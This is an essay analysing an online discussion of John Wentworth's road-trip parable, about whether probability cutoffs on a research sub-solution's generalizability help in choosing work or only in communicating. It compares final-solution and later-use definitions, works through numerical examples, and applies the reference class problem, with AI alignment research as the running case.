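# Are cutoffs on generalizability useful for choosing research, or only for talking about it?

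## Where the question comes from

Researchers usually work on a large problem in parts, and they often have to start on one part before anyone knows how the rest will be solved. A solution to one part is called a sub-solution, and its generalizability is how likely it is to be useful, given the uncertainty about the rest of the problem. A tool that works with any plausible solution to the rest is much more generalizable than a refinement that helps only if the rest is solved in one particular way. A researcher who can estimate this likelihood, even roughly, may also set a cutoff, or threshold, below which work is not worth doing or counts as only weakly general.

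Figures for cutoffs on generalizability came up in a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post. One participant gave a range of 15–30%, then concluded that thresholds are "only useful for communication", which would mean that they help people state their views but not choose what to work on. Another participant later gave figures of 20% and 1%. The short discussion did not settle the question, which applies to any field where people must choose which part of a problem to work on before they can see the whole problem.

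### The drive to Los Angeles

The question comes from a parable that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posted on 7 February 2025. In it, seven friends must plan a drive from a parking lot in San Francisco to their hotel in Los Angeles, in the days before online maps. Alice takes on the central difficulty, choosing the road for most of the way. She eventually settles on the I-5, an inland highway, and in the meantime the other six try to help.

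Four of them waste their time. The Subproblem Solver finds a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, because San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles, but the I-5 doesn't pass through that area. The Forward Chainer starts from the parking lot and looks for roads that run south and slightly east, but the fastest way begins by going east to reach the I-5. The Backward Chainer starts from the hotel and looks for roads that run north and slightly west. This also fails, though only a few routes looked better than the I-5 by that criterion, and Wentworth attributes the near miss to luck. The Clever One foresees that the car will need fuel and finds a gas station about halfway, in Paso Robles, near the coast, but the friends fill up somewhere on the I-5 instead.

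The Very General Helper buys snacks, which are welcome on any route. The last friend, whom Wentworth calls The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit, sees at the start that Alice's choice will change everyone else's task, and looks for a part of the task that will still matter after she chooses. The mountains north of Los Angeles have only a couple of easy passes, one for the I-5 and one near the coast for route 1. This friend works out directions to the hotel from both, and has the right ones ready when Alice announces that she has chosen the I-5.

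In the gas station example, the Clever One was right that every route requires fuel, but her mistake was to meet that general need with one particular station. Wentworth therefore asks that both the choice of subproblem and its solution be general. The friends could have reached Paso Robles from the I-5, but another station was a better choice. A sub-solution can therefore be compatible with the final plan and still be left out of it.

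A little notation makes the parable exact. Write *p(r)* for the probability that Alice ends up choosing route *r*. The generalizability of a piece of work *s* is then

*G(s)* = the sum of *p(r)* over all routes *r* on which the friends would actually use *s*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the friends have a 60% chance of taking the I-5, a 30% chance of taking the coastal route, and a 10% chance of doing anything else. The station in Paso Robles scores 30% if they would use it only on the coastal route. Directions from the I-5 pass score 60%, directions from the coastal pass score 30%, and the two sets together score 90%. Snacks score 100%. The friend who thought it through threw away half of what she prepared, and she succeeded because she covered both likely routes. The percentage therefore depends on what one counts as a single piece of work, which is easy to overlook when people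 quote percentages for whole projects.

### Why work outside the bottleneck has to fit

In Wentworth's argument, choosing the main road is the bottleneck, meaning the hardest or most expensive part of a problem, whose solution reshapes the other parts. If a solution to the bottleneck fits badly with work that others have already done, their work has to change, because finding new answers to the easy parts takes less effort than finding a second answer to the hard one. Whoever solves the bottleneck can therefore largely ignore the rest of the problem. Somebody working on another part needs a solution that fits many possible outcomes, because they don't know how the bottleneck will be solved.

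Wentworth adds that people often aim for a modest contribution because they would rather not think about the central difficulties. They then have little idea what a solution to those difficulties might look like, which makes their task harder in this one respect than the central one. He claims that unless they select for robust generality, the small contribution they expect to make will most likely be "completely worthless".

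He addresses the lesson to a research field whose name he leaves blank for the reader to fill in, then admits in a footnote that he means "AI alignment/safety". Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and it suits the argument because nobody can yet say what a full solution for very capable systems would be.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, criticized a weak point in the argument, its picture of how fields are built. He said that in many fields, most of the work consists of slightly improving small components that hardly interfere with one another. He named medicine, mechanical engineering, education, computer chess and SAT solving (the design of programs that find out whether a logical formula can be true). His main example was making AI systems more capable, where he thought the effects of the components mostly multiply. If performance is the product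 of several factors, a 10% gain in one factor raises performance by 10%, whatever happens to the others. Almost every sub-solution in such a field generalizes, so a warning about worthless work rarely applies.

Wentworth replied that people have already solved the big central problems in these fields, so only small pieces remain. If the current approach cannot solve some problem at all, that problem is a new bottleneck, and refinements to the current approach will probably not carry over to the one that eventually solves it. A mechanical engineer in the discussion said that over any five years or so, one or a few large obstacles hold robotics back: gearboxes at one time, later motors or processing delays, and at the time of the discussion batteries and machine vision. Once a component is good enough, work on it turns into small revisions. On this account, a field can fit Wentworth's description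 in one period and Greenblatt's in the next.

Wentworth and Greenblatt disagreed about alignment itself. Wentworth thought it extremely obvious that the field's methods will change fundamentally before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt doubted that the change must come before AI systems can take over all research from people, at which point the systems would adapt the work themselves. Wentworth answered that unless people understand what will carry over, they won't be able to tell sound alignment research by an AI from research that only looks sound. Two people who hold these positions will assign very different percentages to the same present-day alignment work, even if they agree on every detail of it. The moderator who featured the post on the site also remarked that it gives no argument about how far any given field has a central bottleneck.

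Another commenter questioned the assumption of ignorance. They suggested that someone who thinks there is a 65% chance Alice will take the I-5 can reasonably prepare for that route, keep watching for signs that she will choose another, and accept that the work may be wasted. Wentworth agreed, and said the difficult case is when the space of possibilities is huge and nobody can even list the possible routes. This is a considerable concession, because it means that "robust" generality need not come anywhere near certainty. Wentworth gave no number for how far below 65% the probability can be.

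Wentworth did, however, treat generalizability as a guide to choosing research. A commenter named Kaj had argued that a field may do well to have many people working on subproblems that turn out to be useless, since nobody can tell in advance which subproblem will supply the missing piece. Wentworth agreed that prediction is hard but not that it is hopeless. He said that much research is predictably worthless, and that robust generalizability is the main test he knows for recognizing it. Another commenter objected that this considers only one part of expected value, since work that will probably be irrelevant in eighteen months may still be worth doing if success would change everything.

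### The exchange on cutoffs

The percentages come from a separate thread under the same post. A commenter who shared Greenblatt's objection started the thread and asked the questions in most of it. This questioner thought that a large stock of weakly generalizable solutions has value in advance, even if only a few of them prove valuable in the end, and compared insisting on solutions that suit every case to playing a game using only moves that ignore the opponent. The questioner also thought that people undervalue such work because it is unpleasant to be the researcher whose results turn out not to matter.

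A commenter, JavaNotMocha, replied that general solutions matter especially in fields with many possible solutions and few researchers, such as alignment, and that a field like cancer research might be different. JavaNotMocha then suggested that the two of them might draw the line between "weakly" and "strongly" generalizable in different places, and put their own transition at around 15–30%. This first cutoff in the thread was modest. It was a rough range for when one person would switch from "weakly" to "strongly", and JavaNotMocha did not say that work below it is a waste of time. It was also unclear what the percentages measured, since JavaNotMocha spoke of "feasibility" at this point and defined generalizability only in a later comment.

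The questioner doubted the contrast with cancer, and then turned to the number. They said they were not used to putting probabilities on such abstract things. They asked how generalizability is distributed over the population of projects that a speaker has in mind, and why a threshold would mean anything when one could simply say that "more general is better". They had no intuition about the threshold, but on the baseline distribution they suspected a deeper difference. JavaNotMocha seemed to picture a field with one or a few central problems, while the questioner pictured many problems, with centrality mostly a convenient way of telling the story afterwards. In their example, ageing may contribute to many diseases, but people who study those diseases solve many small problems that have no direct bearing on ageing, and it would make little sense to rate their work by its contribution to solving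 ageing.

JavaNotMocha withdrew the remark about cancer as careless and defined generalizability as final-solution generalizability, the probability that a sub-solution is part of the final solution, assuming the whole problem gets solved. JavaNotMocha agreed that more general is better, and thought value rises linearly with generalizability or slightly faster, since plans can rely more heavily on a more dependable part. Such a curve has no special point at 15% or 30%. But the two of them had been judging "weakly" and "strongly" general work differently, and concrete numbers like these might show that they agreed about the baseline distribution and differed only over words. JavaNotMocha therefore concluded that thresholds are only useful for communication.

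For example, if one person calls a project with a 10% chance of use "weakly general" and another calls it "strongly general", they may appear to disagree even though both would put the chance at 10%. Stating their cutoffs clears this up, but the cutoffs have no further use. To decide what to work on, JavaNotMocha proposed comparing projects by ratios, asking whether a less general solution makes up for its lower generalizability in tractability (how easy a sub-solution is to identify and complete) and usefulness (how much it is worth if it works and somebody uses it). JavaNotMocha expected that it usually would not, and for the time being searched mostly for general solutions.

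The questioner then introduced the 20% and 1% figures. They preferred later-use generalizability, the probability that later work uses a piece of work, whether or not anyone solves the whole problem. They wrote that 20% generalizability is worth a person's time on their own model, and that 1% is enough on JavaNotMocha's model. JavaNotMocha had made the remark about communication earlier, to explain the 15–30% figure, in reply to the questioner asking why a threshold should mean anything.

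The two percentages also measure different things, so they do not show that the questioner was twenty times as demanding as JavaNotMocha. A piece of work may have a fair chance of helping some later project but a very small chance of surviving into a complete solution. The questioner supplied the 1% on JavaNotMocha's behalf, gave no derivation for either number, and mentioned no costs.

JavaNotMocha replied that the probabilities of success among typical good candidates vary very widely under both definitions, and that generalizability should get more weight within that spread than the questioner seemed to give it. They neither accepted the two cutoffs nor offered others. They granted that marginal improvements are good in fields like medicine, and perhaps in AI safety, and estimated a 35% chance of finding a "semi-robust" solution good enough to prevent AI from killing everyone. That estimate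 is a forecast about the whole field and can't be used to judge how general a single project should be.

### Two readings of a cutoff

The figures in the thread can be read in two ways. A cutoff may be a rule for choosing research, where work above a certain level is taken up and work below it is not. The questioner's wording suggests this reading, since calling 20% worth a person's time implies something about how that person should spend it. Such a rule depends on a break-even cutoff, which is the generalizability at which a project's expected payoff equals its cost, including the value of the researcher's best alternative. This point can exist even if value rises in a straight line with generalizability, because the line can still cross the project's cost. Whether 20% or 1% is anywhere near that point depends on payoffs and costs that nobody in the thread stated.

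A cutoff may also be a report of a view. Somebody who says "my transition is around 15–30%" tells others how they use the word "strongly", and perhaps something about the projects they usually see. The figure can be accurate even if no decision depends on it. But the listener has to know which probability the speaker means and which population of projects they have in mind, and JavaNotMocha and the questioner initially differed on both.

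## What generalizability measures: final solutions or later use

JavaNotMocha measured generalizability by inclusion in the final solution, while the questioner measured it by use in later work. Writing both definitions as conditional probabilities makes it easier to see what each leaves out.

### Two conditional probabilities

For a sub-solution *s*, write *C* for the event that a researcher completes it, and *S* for the event that somebody eventually solves the whole problem. Write *F* for the event that *s* is part of that solution, and *U* for the event that some later work uses *s*. Then

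final-solution generalizability = *P*(*F*, given *C* and *S*)

later-use generalizability = *P*(*U*, given *C*).

Both figures are conditional on the researcher finishing, because the difficulty of finishing belongs to tractability. Neither person stated this condition, but JavaNotMocha treated tractability separately, and the comparison is fair only if both figures exclude it.

Only the final-solution definition is conditional on *S*, and this condition has a large effect. Two people who give alignment a 5% and a 90% chance of success can still agree that a technique has a 10% chance of being in the solution, if there ever is one. Their estimates of later use may differ, because anything that stops a field from finishing may also stop people from building on its results.

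Final-solution generalizability gives no credit to a result that helped someone find the solution but isn't part of it, or to one that did some good for twenty years before the solution arrived. Later-use generalizability doesn't measure how much the use helped or whether the later work led to anything useful. It also needs a time limit, because someone may eventually use even an obscure result. And it needs a rule for what counts as use, which affects any measured rate of use as well.

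Neither definition depends on whether somebody else would have supplied the same piece. Kaj, who had defended work on subproblems that may turn out to be useless, sketched a model in which this matters. In it, theorists make discoveries by generalizing over empirical results, so the supply of results limits the number of possible discoveries. Past a certain point, an extra theorist mostly gets credit for something another theorist would have found. Such a discovery could score highly under both definitions and still add very little.

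### The road trip in figures

Suppose the seven friends give the I-5 a 65% chance, the coastal route 25%, and anything else 10%. Suppose also that they reach Los Angeles, and that the roads the Forward Chainer and the Backward Chainer found fit only the coastal route.

| Contribution | Routes on which the friends would use it | Final-solution generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo | Coast | 25% |
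| Roads running south from the parking lot | Coast | 25% |
| Roads running north and west from the hotel | Coast | 25% |
| Gas station in Paso Robles | Coast | 25% |
| Directions to the hotel from the I-5 pass | I-5 | 65% |
| Directions to the hotel from both passes | I-5 and coast | 90% |
| Snacks | All | 100% |

Alice has no row, because the road she settles on is the main part of the final solution, whichever road it is.

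Wentworth called the first four contributions completely useless, and they were on the day Alice chose the I-5. But before she chose, each had a one-in-four chance of being useful with these odds, which is within JavaNotMocha's 15–30% range. Making a contribution that turns out useless at those odds is not clear evidence of bad judgement. Wentworth's warning is much stronger when there are many possible routes. With forty equally likely roads, a gas station on one of them would score 2.5%, while the snacks would still score 100%.

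The snacks also show that it can be unclear what counts as part of the final solution. They are part of the trip but not the route, so they score 100% if the friends were planning the trip and zero if they were planning the route. Maps have the same problem, because they help with every route but aren't part of any. One commenter pointed out that anyone planning a route by hand starts by finding reasonably up-to-date maps, and that better tools for gathering information almost always generalize. The commenter's example from medicine was the microscope, "a better magnifying glass" whose importance hardly anyone could have guessed.

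### Work that never enters the route

Another commenter changed the example so that the friends have not yet chosen a city, but one of them wants to start looking for a hotel. This friend could work out how to choose hotels in general, or help the group decide what sort of hotel it wants, and both would be useful whichever city the group chooses. The friend could also pick hotels in random cities. The commenter thought that even this has some value, because the group might choose one of those cities and because finding hotels is one of the best ways to learn how to do it.

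Suppose the friends are equally likely to stay in any of twenty cities. A hotel in one of them has at most a 5% chance of being where they stay. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that whoever books the real hotel uses lessons from the practice, such as which questions to ask and what a fair price is. Final-solution generalizability is then at most 5%, and later-use generalizability is at least 60%.

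A defender of the final-solution definition could answer that the piece of work is the skill, which does enter the final plan. The commenter expected this reply and imagined Wentworth approving of practice bookings as long as they belong to a plan for acquiring a generalizable skill. The commenter agreed that this would be ideal, but worried that urging people to do only the most important thing leaves them paralysed when they need to start somewhere. Someone else suggested finding out which hotel chains suit the friends on price and features, so that once they choose a city they only have to check whether one of those chains has a convenient branch there. That work serves the goal and hardly depends on anything the friends don't yet know.

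Wentworth's own advice fits later use surprisingly well. He once considered how someone in 1940 should have tried to build a solid-state amplifier (one without vacuum tubes), when nobody yet knew how. He suggested finding ways to build prototypes quickly and to make the electric fields and charges inside materials visible. None of these would be part of the finished amplifier. Read literally, JavaNotMocha's definition gives them a score near zero, even though Wentworth chose them because so many possible ways of building the amplifier would need them. To cover what he recommends, the definition has to include the means of reaching a solution.

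### Three reasons for preferring later use

The questioner's first reason was that they doubted there were central problems, even in the road trip example. Without a central problem, there may be no final solution for a piece of work to belong to. Another commenter similarly compared science to traveling with a map that shows roads but no intersections. People have to drive down each road to see whether it connects to the next, and nobody's work is wasted, though those who find the connecting roads get nearly all the credit. A researcher who shows that a road is a dead end saves others the drive. The finished route will not include that road, so the work has later use but no final-solution generalizability.

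The questioner also valued temporary improvements, such as the current state of HIV/AIDS in rich countries, where drugs control the virus without curing the infection. If a cure makes these drugs obsolete, they will not be part of the final solution, even though they have given people years of life. The questioner wanted to discount the future as well, so that a benefit next year counts for more than the same benefit decades from now, but a final-solution figure doesn't account for when benefits arrive.

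JavaNotMocha could try rating the drugs in such cases as very useful but low in generalizability. But if the parts are multiplied together, a final-solution figure of zero makes the product zero, however useful the drugs are. Temporary work must either be accounted for separately or fall under a definition of generalizability that counts its use.

The questioner's last reason was that even if a field does consist of one central problem with others around it, people are unlikely to identify that problem correctly in advance, or to judge how relevant a given solution is to it. They can more easily predict whether a solution will help with nearby work. This is probably the best of the three reasons for someone who has to put a number on generalizability, since it holds even if Wentworth is right about how fields are structured.

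The questioner's caveat to this definition is that islands or cliques arise in practice, where problems and solutions are useful only to one another. If ten projects each exist to support the next, and none has any use outside the group, nine of the ten have a later-use generalizability of 100%. An assessor could count only use outside the group, but would then need some view of what the wider field is for, which is the sort of judgement the definition was supposed to avoid.

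In his reply to Kaj, Wentworth said that work which turns out to be relevant to other people in unexpected ways will predictably be the robustly generalizable work. If that is true, there is little need to choose between the two definitions, because both would put projects in roughly the same order and nearby usefulness would be a fair guide to the rest. He gave no evidence for the claim. Another commenter asked ironically whether it was robustly generalizable to notice that bacteria weren't growing next to a mould, or that photographic film had fogged with no obvious source of light. Observations like these led to penicillin and the discovery of radioactivity, and it is hard to see how a test of generality would have picked them out beforehand.

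### Why JavaNotMocha chose the final solution

JavaNotMocha's main stated reason was to keep generality separate from power. They acknowledged that one could use expected utility instead if some full solutions are better than others. Suppose the coastal drive takes three hours longer than the I-5. Directions from the coastal pass are then part of a worse trip, but their generalizability is still 25%, and the extra hours reduce their usefulness instead. Lowering the 25% to reflect the slower drive, and later multiplying by usefulness, would count the three hours twice.

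This argument supports separating probability from value. A careful person can also do that with later use, but it is harder because "use" covers everything from a passing citation to a method a whole field depends on, and people naturally think of the important uses first.

JavaNotMocha also listed what they saw as the central problems of AI safety, which a final solution would have to solve: how to make an AI do what people want under immense adversarial pressure, how to get the technical methods into the capable AI systems that companies and governments control, and what people want the AI to do in the first place. This list gives "part of the final solution" a meaning even though nobody has the solution. JavaNotMocha took the space of possible solutions to be enormous, and thought that Wentworth did too. In a space that large, a line of research can be useful to related research for years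 without leading toward the solution.

They did not apply this strictly. Self-other overlap is a proposal to train AI systems to represent themselves and others in similar ways. They could imagine it working for systems close to superintelligence, though they doubted that its effects would survive once an AI reflected on itself. Their final solution could therefore include a fairly modest technique.

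### Whether there is a final solution to be part of

How much the figures from the two definitions differ depends on whether Greenblatt or Wentworth is right about how a field is built. In the fields Greenblatt described, each small gain keeps contributing its share as others arrive. Such a field may never reach a final solution, but the best system at some future date can stand in for one. That system will still contain most of what people used along the way, so the two figures will be close. If Wentworth is right about a field, its researchers may use one another's results for years, until somebody solves the bottleneck and most of those results become irrelevant at once. Later-use figures can then be high while final-solution figures are tiny.

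The same subject can look like either kind of field, depending on what people are trying to finish. The mechanical engineer in the discussion said that the bottleneck in designing something like a surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools it must hold and how far it must move, because even the best design is wrong if the requirements are. A reply pointed out that a surgical robot is one application, while robotics is a field, and that it is unclear which AI safety resembles. The engineer agreed that robotics as a whole looks more like a lot of small things. Robotics has no finishing point, whereas a surgical robot can be finished, and a given gearbox is either in it or not.

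Greenblatt and Wentworth disagreed about where the finishing point is in AI safety. Greenblatt would put it at the handover, when AI systems take over the research. Wentworth replied that a safe handover already requires the central solution, since people would need to recognize sound research and make sure that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned. Greenblatt asked whether handing over to aliens, or to another group of humans, would also be fatal without a full solution. Wentworth said that handing over to aliens would be fatal, and that with humans it would depend on the details.

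Greenblatt thought that using current strategies carefully, with a lot of work and experimentation, could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Wentworth could hardly imagine any of today's alignment techniques carrying over to far superintelligence. By the end they disagreed slightly less. Greenblatt accepted that planet-sized computers will very likely use something other than machine learning, and Wentworth accepted that somebody could deliberately push today's methods as far as superintelligence, though he thought this very unlikely to happen. Two people might reasonably give the same technique 40% and 2% if the first is estimating whether it will be in use at the handover and the second whether it will still be in use long afterwards.

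Both have since restated their views with little change. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth still aims at robust bottlenecks, problems that would block a broad range of plans. The most robust one he knows is natural abstraction, the idea that the structure of the physical world makes certain concepts suitable for any mind that has to predict it. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules soon destroy all useful information except the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so a human and a superintelligence would have to rely on the same few quantities. He argues that engineering mostly works well where a solid theory already exists. If time is short, he would give some of the work to AI, but he expects human understanding to remain the main limit.

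The update implicitly uses both measures. Its main finished result is natural latents, a set of mathematical conditions that Wentworth describes as a foothold that has already helped his team make a little more progress. He adds that one could reasonably call it the first core mathematical piece of the future theory. The team has already seen the later use, but inclusion in a future theory is still a forecast. A commenter on the update forecast the opposite, calling the theory too simple and "probably basically useless".

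Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety and security organization Redwood Research, returned to the handover in February 2026 in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* He argues that the first AIs we defer to need not be perfectly aligned or wise, because if they start out good enough, they can improve their own alignment and that of their successors. He is fairly confident that something like this process is real, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it would be to start. He also shares part of Wentworth's worry, because these AIs would have to do good work on confusing conceptual questions where people can't check the results effectively. If he is right, a present-day technique could help align the first such AIs, which would then replace it with something better. That technique would have the most valuable kind of later use, but almost no final-solution generalizability.

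In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (summer 2026), Greenblatt repeated his point about independent gains in machine learning, and claimed more generally that machine learning and most other domains suit hill climbing, meaning steady improvement against some measure. He made an exception for physics and mathematics, which depend much more on deep ideas that are hard to find. Patel suggested that the easy gains will be gone by 2030, and that machine learning will then resemble mathematics. Greenblatt conceded that this could be right, but still expected progress to come mostly from complicated infrastructure and good intuitions about experiments. The exception bears on his disagreement with Wentworth, who bases his plan on the view that alignment needs deep theory. If alignment is like physics and mathematics in this respect, Greenblatt's general view gives less reason to expect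 small gains in it to last.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post by another author, treats alignment as a quantity of work. It compares that work in person-years with the development of steam engines and with the Apollo program, and guesses that about 10–20% of it is done. That estimate resembles the cutoffs in the thread, but it measures the progress of a whole field. It also makes more sense for a field where results accumulate than for one where solving a bottleneck means discarding most earlier results.

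### Work that only buys time

A much later comment under Wentworth's post added two characters to the parable. The Time Buyer looks for measures that may fail on the hardest version of the problem but hold off disaster until someone solves the bottleneck. The Trip Canceler tries to persuade everyone to cancel the trip, or at least postpone it, so Alice has plenty of time. The commenter thought both roles were vital in AI safety.

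Neither the Time Buyer nor the Trip Canceler contributes anything to the route. Suppose the Time Buyer raises the chance that somebody solves the whole problem from 40% to 44%. This could be one of the best contributions anyone makes, but its final-solution generalizability is zero, because the definition assumes there will be a solution and covers only what it will contain. The Time Buyer affects only whether there is a solution. The definition can't even be applied to the Trip Canceler, because if the trip never happens, there is no final route to compare anything with.

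The Time Buyer scores a little better on later use. People who favour such work argue that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year, so one contribution adds to everybody else's. But those researchers would be using the extra year, and would hardly say they had used the Time Buyer's results the way they use a theorem or a piece of software. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts buying more time among the key tasks of the AIs that take over, alongside aligning the next generation. Anyone who agrees needs to value this kind of work by its effect on the chance of success, since neither percentage captures it well.

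### How 20% and 1% can agree

To compare the questioner's two cutoffs, one has to convert from one scale to the other. Inclusion in the final solution is itself a kind of later use, so in any future where somebody solves the problem, a piece of work has to find a use and then survive into the solution:

final-solution generalizability = (chance of later use, if somebody solves the problem) × (chance that work which finds a use survives into the solution).

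Suppose a project has a 20% chance of later use whether or not anyone solves the whole problem, and 5% of the results people use survive into the final solution. Its final-solution generalizability is 20% × 5%, or 1%. The project is exactly on both cutoffs, so the two people would make the same decision about it. A 5% survival rate doesn't necessarily mean the work was bad. If later researchers rework a field four times and keep half of what they inherit each time, only about 6% is left.

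The agreement depends on that rate:

| Share of used work that survives | Final-solution figure for a project with 20% later use | Later-use figure for a project with 1% final-solution generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% | 4% |
| 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 50% |

In a field where a quarter of used work survives into the final solution, a project with a 12% chance of later use has a 3% chance of inclusion. It passes the 1% cutoff for inclusion but fails the 20% cutoff for later use, so the 1% cutoff is more permissive. Where only 2% survives, a project with a 40% chance of later use has a 0.8% chance of inclusion. It fails the 1% cutoff but passes the 20% one, so the 20% cutoff is more permissive. Greenblatt would expect a higher survival rate than Wentworth in most fields, so they could accept both cutoffs and still disagree about which is stricter.

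Survival rates also vary between projects in the same field. A map or a microscope may have a 90% chance of later use and no chance of being a component of anything, so no conversion rate applies to it. The chance of later use can even be lower than the chance of inclusion in a finished design. If a part is useful only in the finished design, has a 20% chance of being included in it, and belongs to a field with a 5% chance of finishing, its chance of later use is 20% × 5%, or 1%.

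The questioner gave no survival rate and may not have been converting between scales. "Given yours" could refer to JavaNotMocha's whole picture of the field, in which a part of the final solution might be valuable enough to justify a much lower chance of success. If so, the lower figure also reflects that greater value.

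## The baseline distribution a percentage refers to

Two people can agree on which probability they are estimating and that a project has a 20% chance of use, but disagree about whether 20% is high because they are comparing the project with different sets of projects. The baseline distribution is the distribution of generalizability across the projects used for comparison. JavaNotMocha's definition of generalizability settled what a percentage measures, but not which population of projects to compare it with.

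### The same cutoff in two fields

The table gives invented figures for ten possible projects in each of two fields, ranked from most to least general under the same definition of generalizability. One field has a central problem with many possible solutions, which is how JavaNotMocha pictured alignment. The other has many small problems, where solving one often helps solve others, which is how the questioner pictured most of science.

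| Rank | Field with one central problem | Field of many small problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 12% | 55% |
| 3 | 8% | 40% |
| 4 | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |
| 6 | 2% | 15% |
| 7 | 1% | 12% |
| 8 | 1% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Average | 5.3% | 26.5% |

One project in the central-problem field meets a cutoff of 20%, as do five in the many-problems field. A project at exactly 20% is the best available in the central-problem field but below average in the many-problems field.

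JavaNotMocha puts the transition from "weakly" to "strongly" general at around 15–30%, which gives a similar result. In the central-problem field, nine projects are weakly general, one falls in that range, and none is clearly strong. In the many-problems field, four are weak, three fall in the range, and three are strong. So someone who complains that nearly all work in a field is weakly general may think poorly of the field by an ordinary standard, or may consider the field ordinary and be applying a high standard.

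The 20% here is an absolute cutoff, a fixed level of generalizability. A percentile cutoff is a fixed position in the population, such as the top fifth. The top fifth contains two projects in each field, so a project at 12% passes in the central-problem field while one at 40% fails in the many-problems field. "At least 20%" and "the top 20%" can therefore select very different projects, and converting one into the other requires knowing the baseline distribution.

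A percentile cutoff suits a supervisor with ten possible projects and two students, since two projects will go ahead however good the list is. Its weakness is that anyone can change the result by changing the list. If someone adds ten hopeless projects to the many-problems field, the top fifth grows from two projects to four, and the projects at 40% and 30% now pass although nobody has learned anything new about them. Padding the list doesn't change which projects pass an absolute cutoff, but it makes the cutoff look more selective, because five passes out of twenty sounds stricter than five out of ten.

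People also tend to leave the weakest projects out of the population they picture. In a later comment, JavaNotMocha wrote about the spread among "typical optimal-from-our-perspective solutions", meaning candidates that already look best to the people choosing. A project in the middle of that group might be in the top tenth of everything researchers in the field work on.

A cutoff alone can't show whether two people agree about the baseline distribution, though JavaNotMocha hoped it might. Both can say 20% while one pictures the central-problem field and the other the many-problems field. They would find out sooner if each also said what share of projects passes, for example "20%, which about one project in ten reaches".

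### How finely to divide the work

Even people who have the same field in mind can divide it into larger or smaller pieces. Suppose a class of cancer therapies has a 30% chance of containing the answer. If the class has thirty equally likely candidates and only one can be the answer, each has a 1% chance. A researcher could describe the same work as developing this class of therapies, which is above a 20% cutoff, or as testing one candidate, which is far below it.

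Both figures are correct, because they are probabilities of different events. The candidates are mutually exclusive, so grouping twenty of them at 1% each gives a probability of 20%. Splitting each candidate into three equally likely dosing schedules, only one of which can work, gives a third of a percent per schedule. The same work can therefore fall on either side of almost any cutoff, depending on the level of detail, or grain, of its description.

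The effect is weaker if candidates can succeed together. If the class has a 30% chance of containing the answer, and that answer would combine three of the thirty candidates, each candidate has a 3% chance of being included. The effect disappears for work that all thirty candidates need. A method of delivering any therapy in the class to the tumour would be useful whichever candidate succeeded, so that one project has the full 30% chance. A high figure quoted for a broad area could therefore mean that one finished piece of work would serve the whole area, or it could be only the sum of many small chances.

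JavaNotMocha ran into this problem when suggesting that cancer research has fewer possible solutions than alignment, and later admitted to having divided the two fields differently. They had sorted cancer research into immunotherapies, treatments that act on epigenetics or stem cells, and "other". Having only three categories made the field look small, but "other" covered everything they had not listed, and they later thought it probably contained the best solution.

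Two equally uncertain fields can fare differently under the same cutoff if one is divided into finer groups than the other. Suppose each field has 300 approaches, all equally likely to be the answer. If someone sorts the first field into three equal groups and the second into sixty, each group has about a 33% chance of containing the answer in the first field and 1.7% in the second. A 20% cutoff then passes every group in the first field and none in the second, although a researcher who picks a single approach has a one-in-300 chance in either field.

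JavaNotMocha also conceded that dividing cancer this way had grouped many small problems, whose solutions might be weakly general, into a "bottleneck". The questioner had made the same complaint about treating ageing as the central problem behind many diseases. A broad enough label can make any field appear to have a central problem. But unlike Alice's choice of road, "other cancer treatments" has no single solution that could change the rest of the field.

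### The reference class problem

A project described in the same detail can also have several percentages, because it belongs to several populations at once. Suppose that 12% of antibody projects lead to a treatment, that only 2% of pancreatic cancer projects do, and that nobody has kept records on projects that are both. A project on an antibody against pancreatic cancer would then pass a 5% cutoff as antibody research but fail it as pancreatic cancer research.

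Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach held that no formal rule settles a conflict like this one. He thought the only remedy was to gather more information about cases that belong to both classes. Here, that would mean waiting for more antibody projects on pancreatic cancer.

A common reply is to prefer the more specific class, because it takes more of what one knows into account. But information about a specific class is often vague, even when the frequency in a broader class is known precisely. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that one can often use the broader frequency to derive a precise estimate for the specific class, and rely on that. An assessor who knows the rate for all antibody projects may therefore be able to estimate the rate for a subgroup with few records. This doesn't decide which features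 should define the subgroup, though, and with enough features each class would contain only one project.

Ideally, an assessor would find a class that nobody could divide further in a way that changed the rate. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that this condition covers every possible way of dividing the data, so nobody can verify it with finite data. The paper also argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem considerably for people who estimate many probabilities at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. A funder with records of thousands of projects is therefore better placed than a researcher assessing one.

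In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes a metaphysical version of the problem, about what a thing's probability is, from an epistemological one, about which probability should guide our reasoning. He argues that the metaphysical version goes away once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. On this view, the antibody project has one chance of success given that it is an antibody project and another given that it is a pancreatic cancer project, and the two do not conflict. He concedes that the epistemological version remains.

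The definitions of generalizability already include conditions, such as the researcher finishing the work. Hájek's proposal amounts to adding the population to them. If *K* is the class of projects that the speaker has in mind, later-use generalizability becomes

*P*(*U*, given *C* and *K*),

where *U* is use in later work and *C* is completion. Once a speaker names *K*, the listener knows what the percentage refers to. The listener still has to judge whether *K* is a sensible class for the project they are deciding about.

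### Choosing a unit

One of the more defensible ways to divide work is by a single researcher's project, meaning the work that one person would take up or drop as a whole. That person's decision affects the whole project. The questioner may have had a similar unit in mind, since they called 20% generalizability "worth a person's time", though they didn't say how much time.

With this unit, the researcher who tests one candidate therapy has a 1% project, even if she prefers to describe it as work on the whole class. In the parable, the friend who prepared directions from both mountain passes has a single project with the combined percentage, because she could finish both sets before Alice chose.

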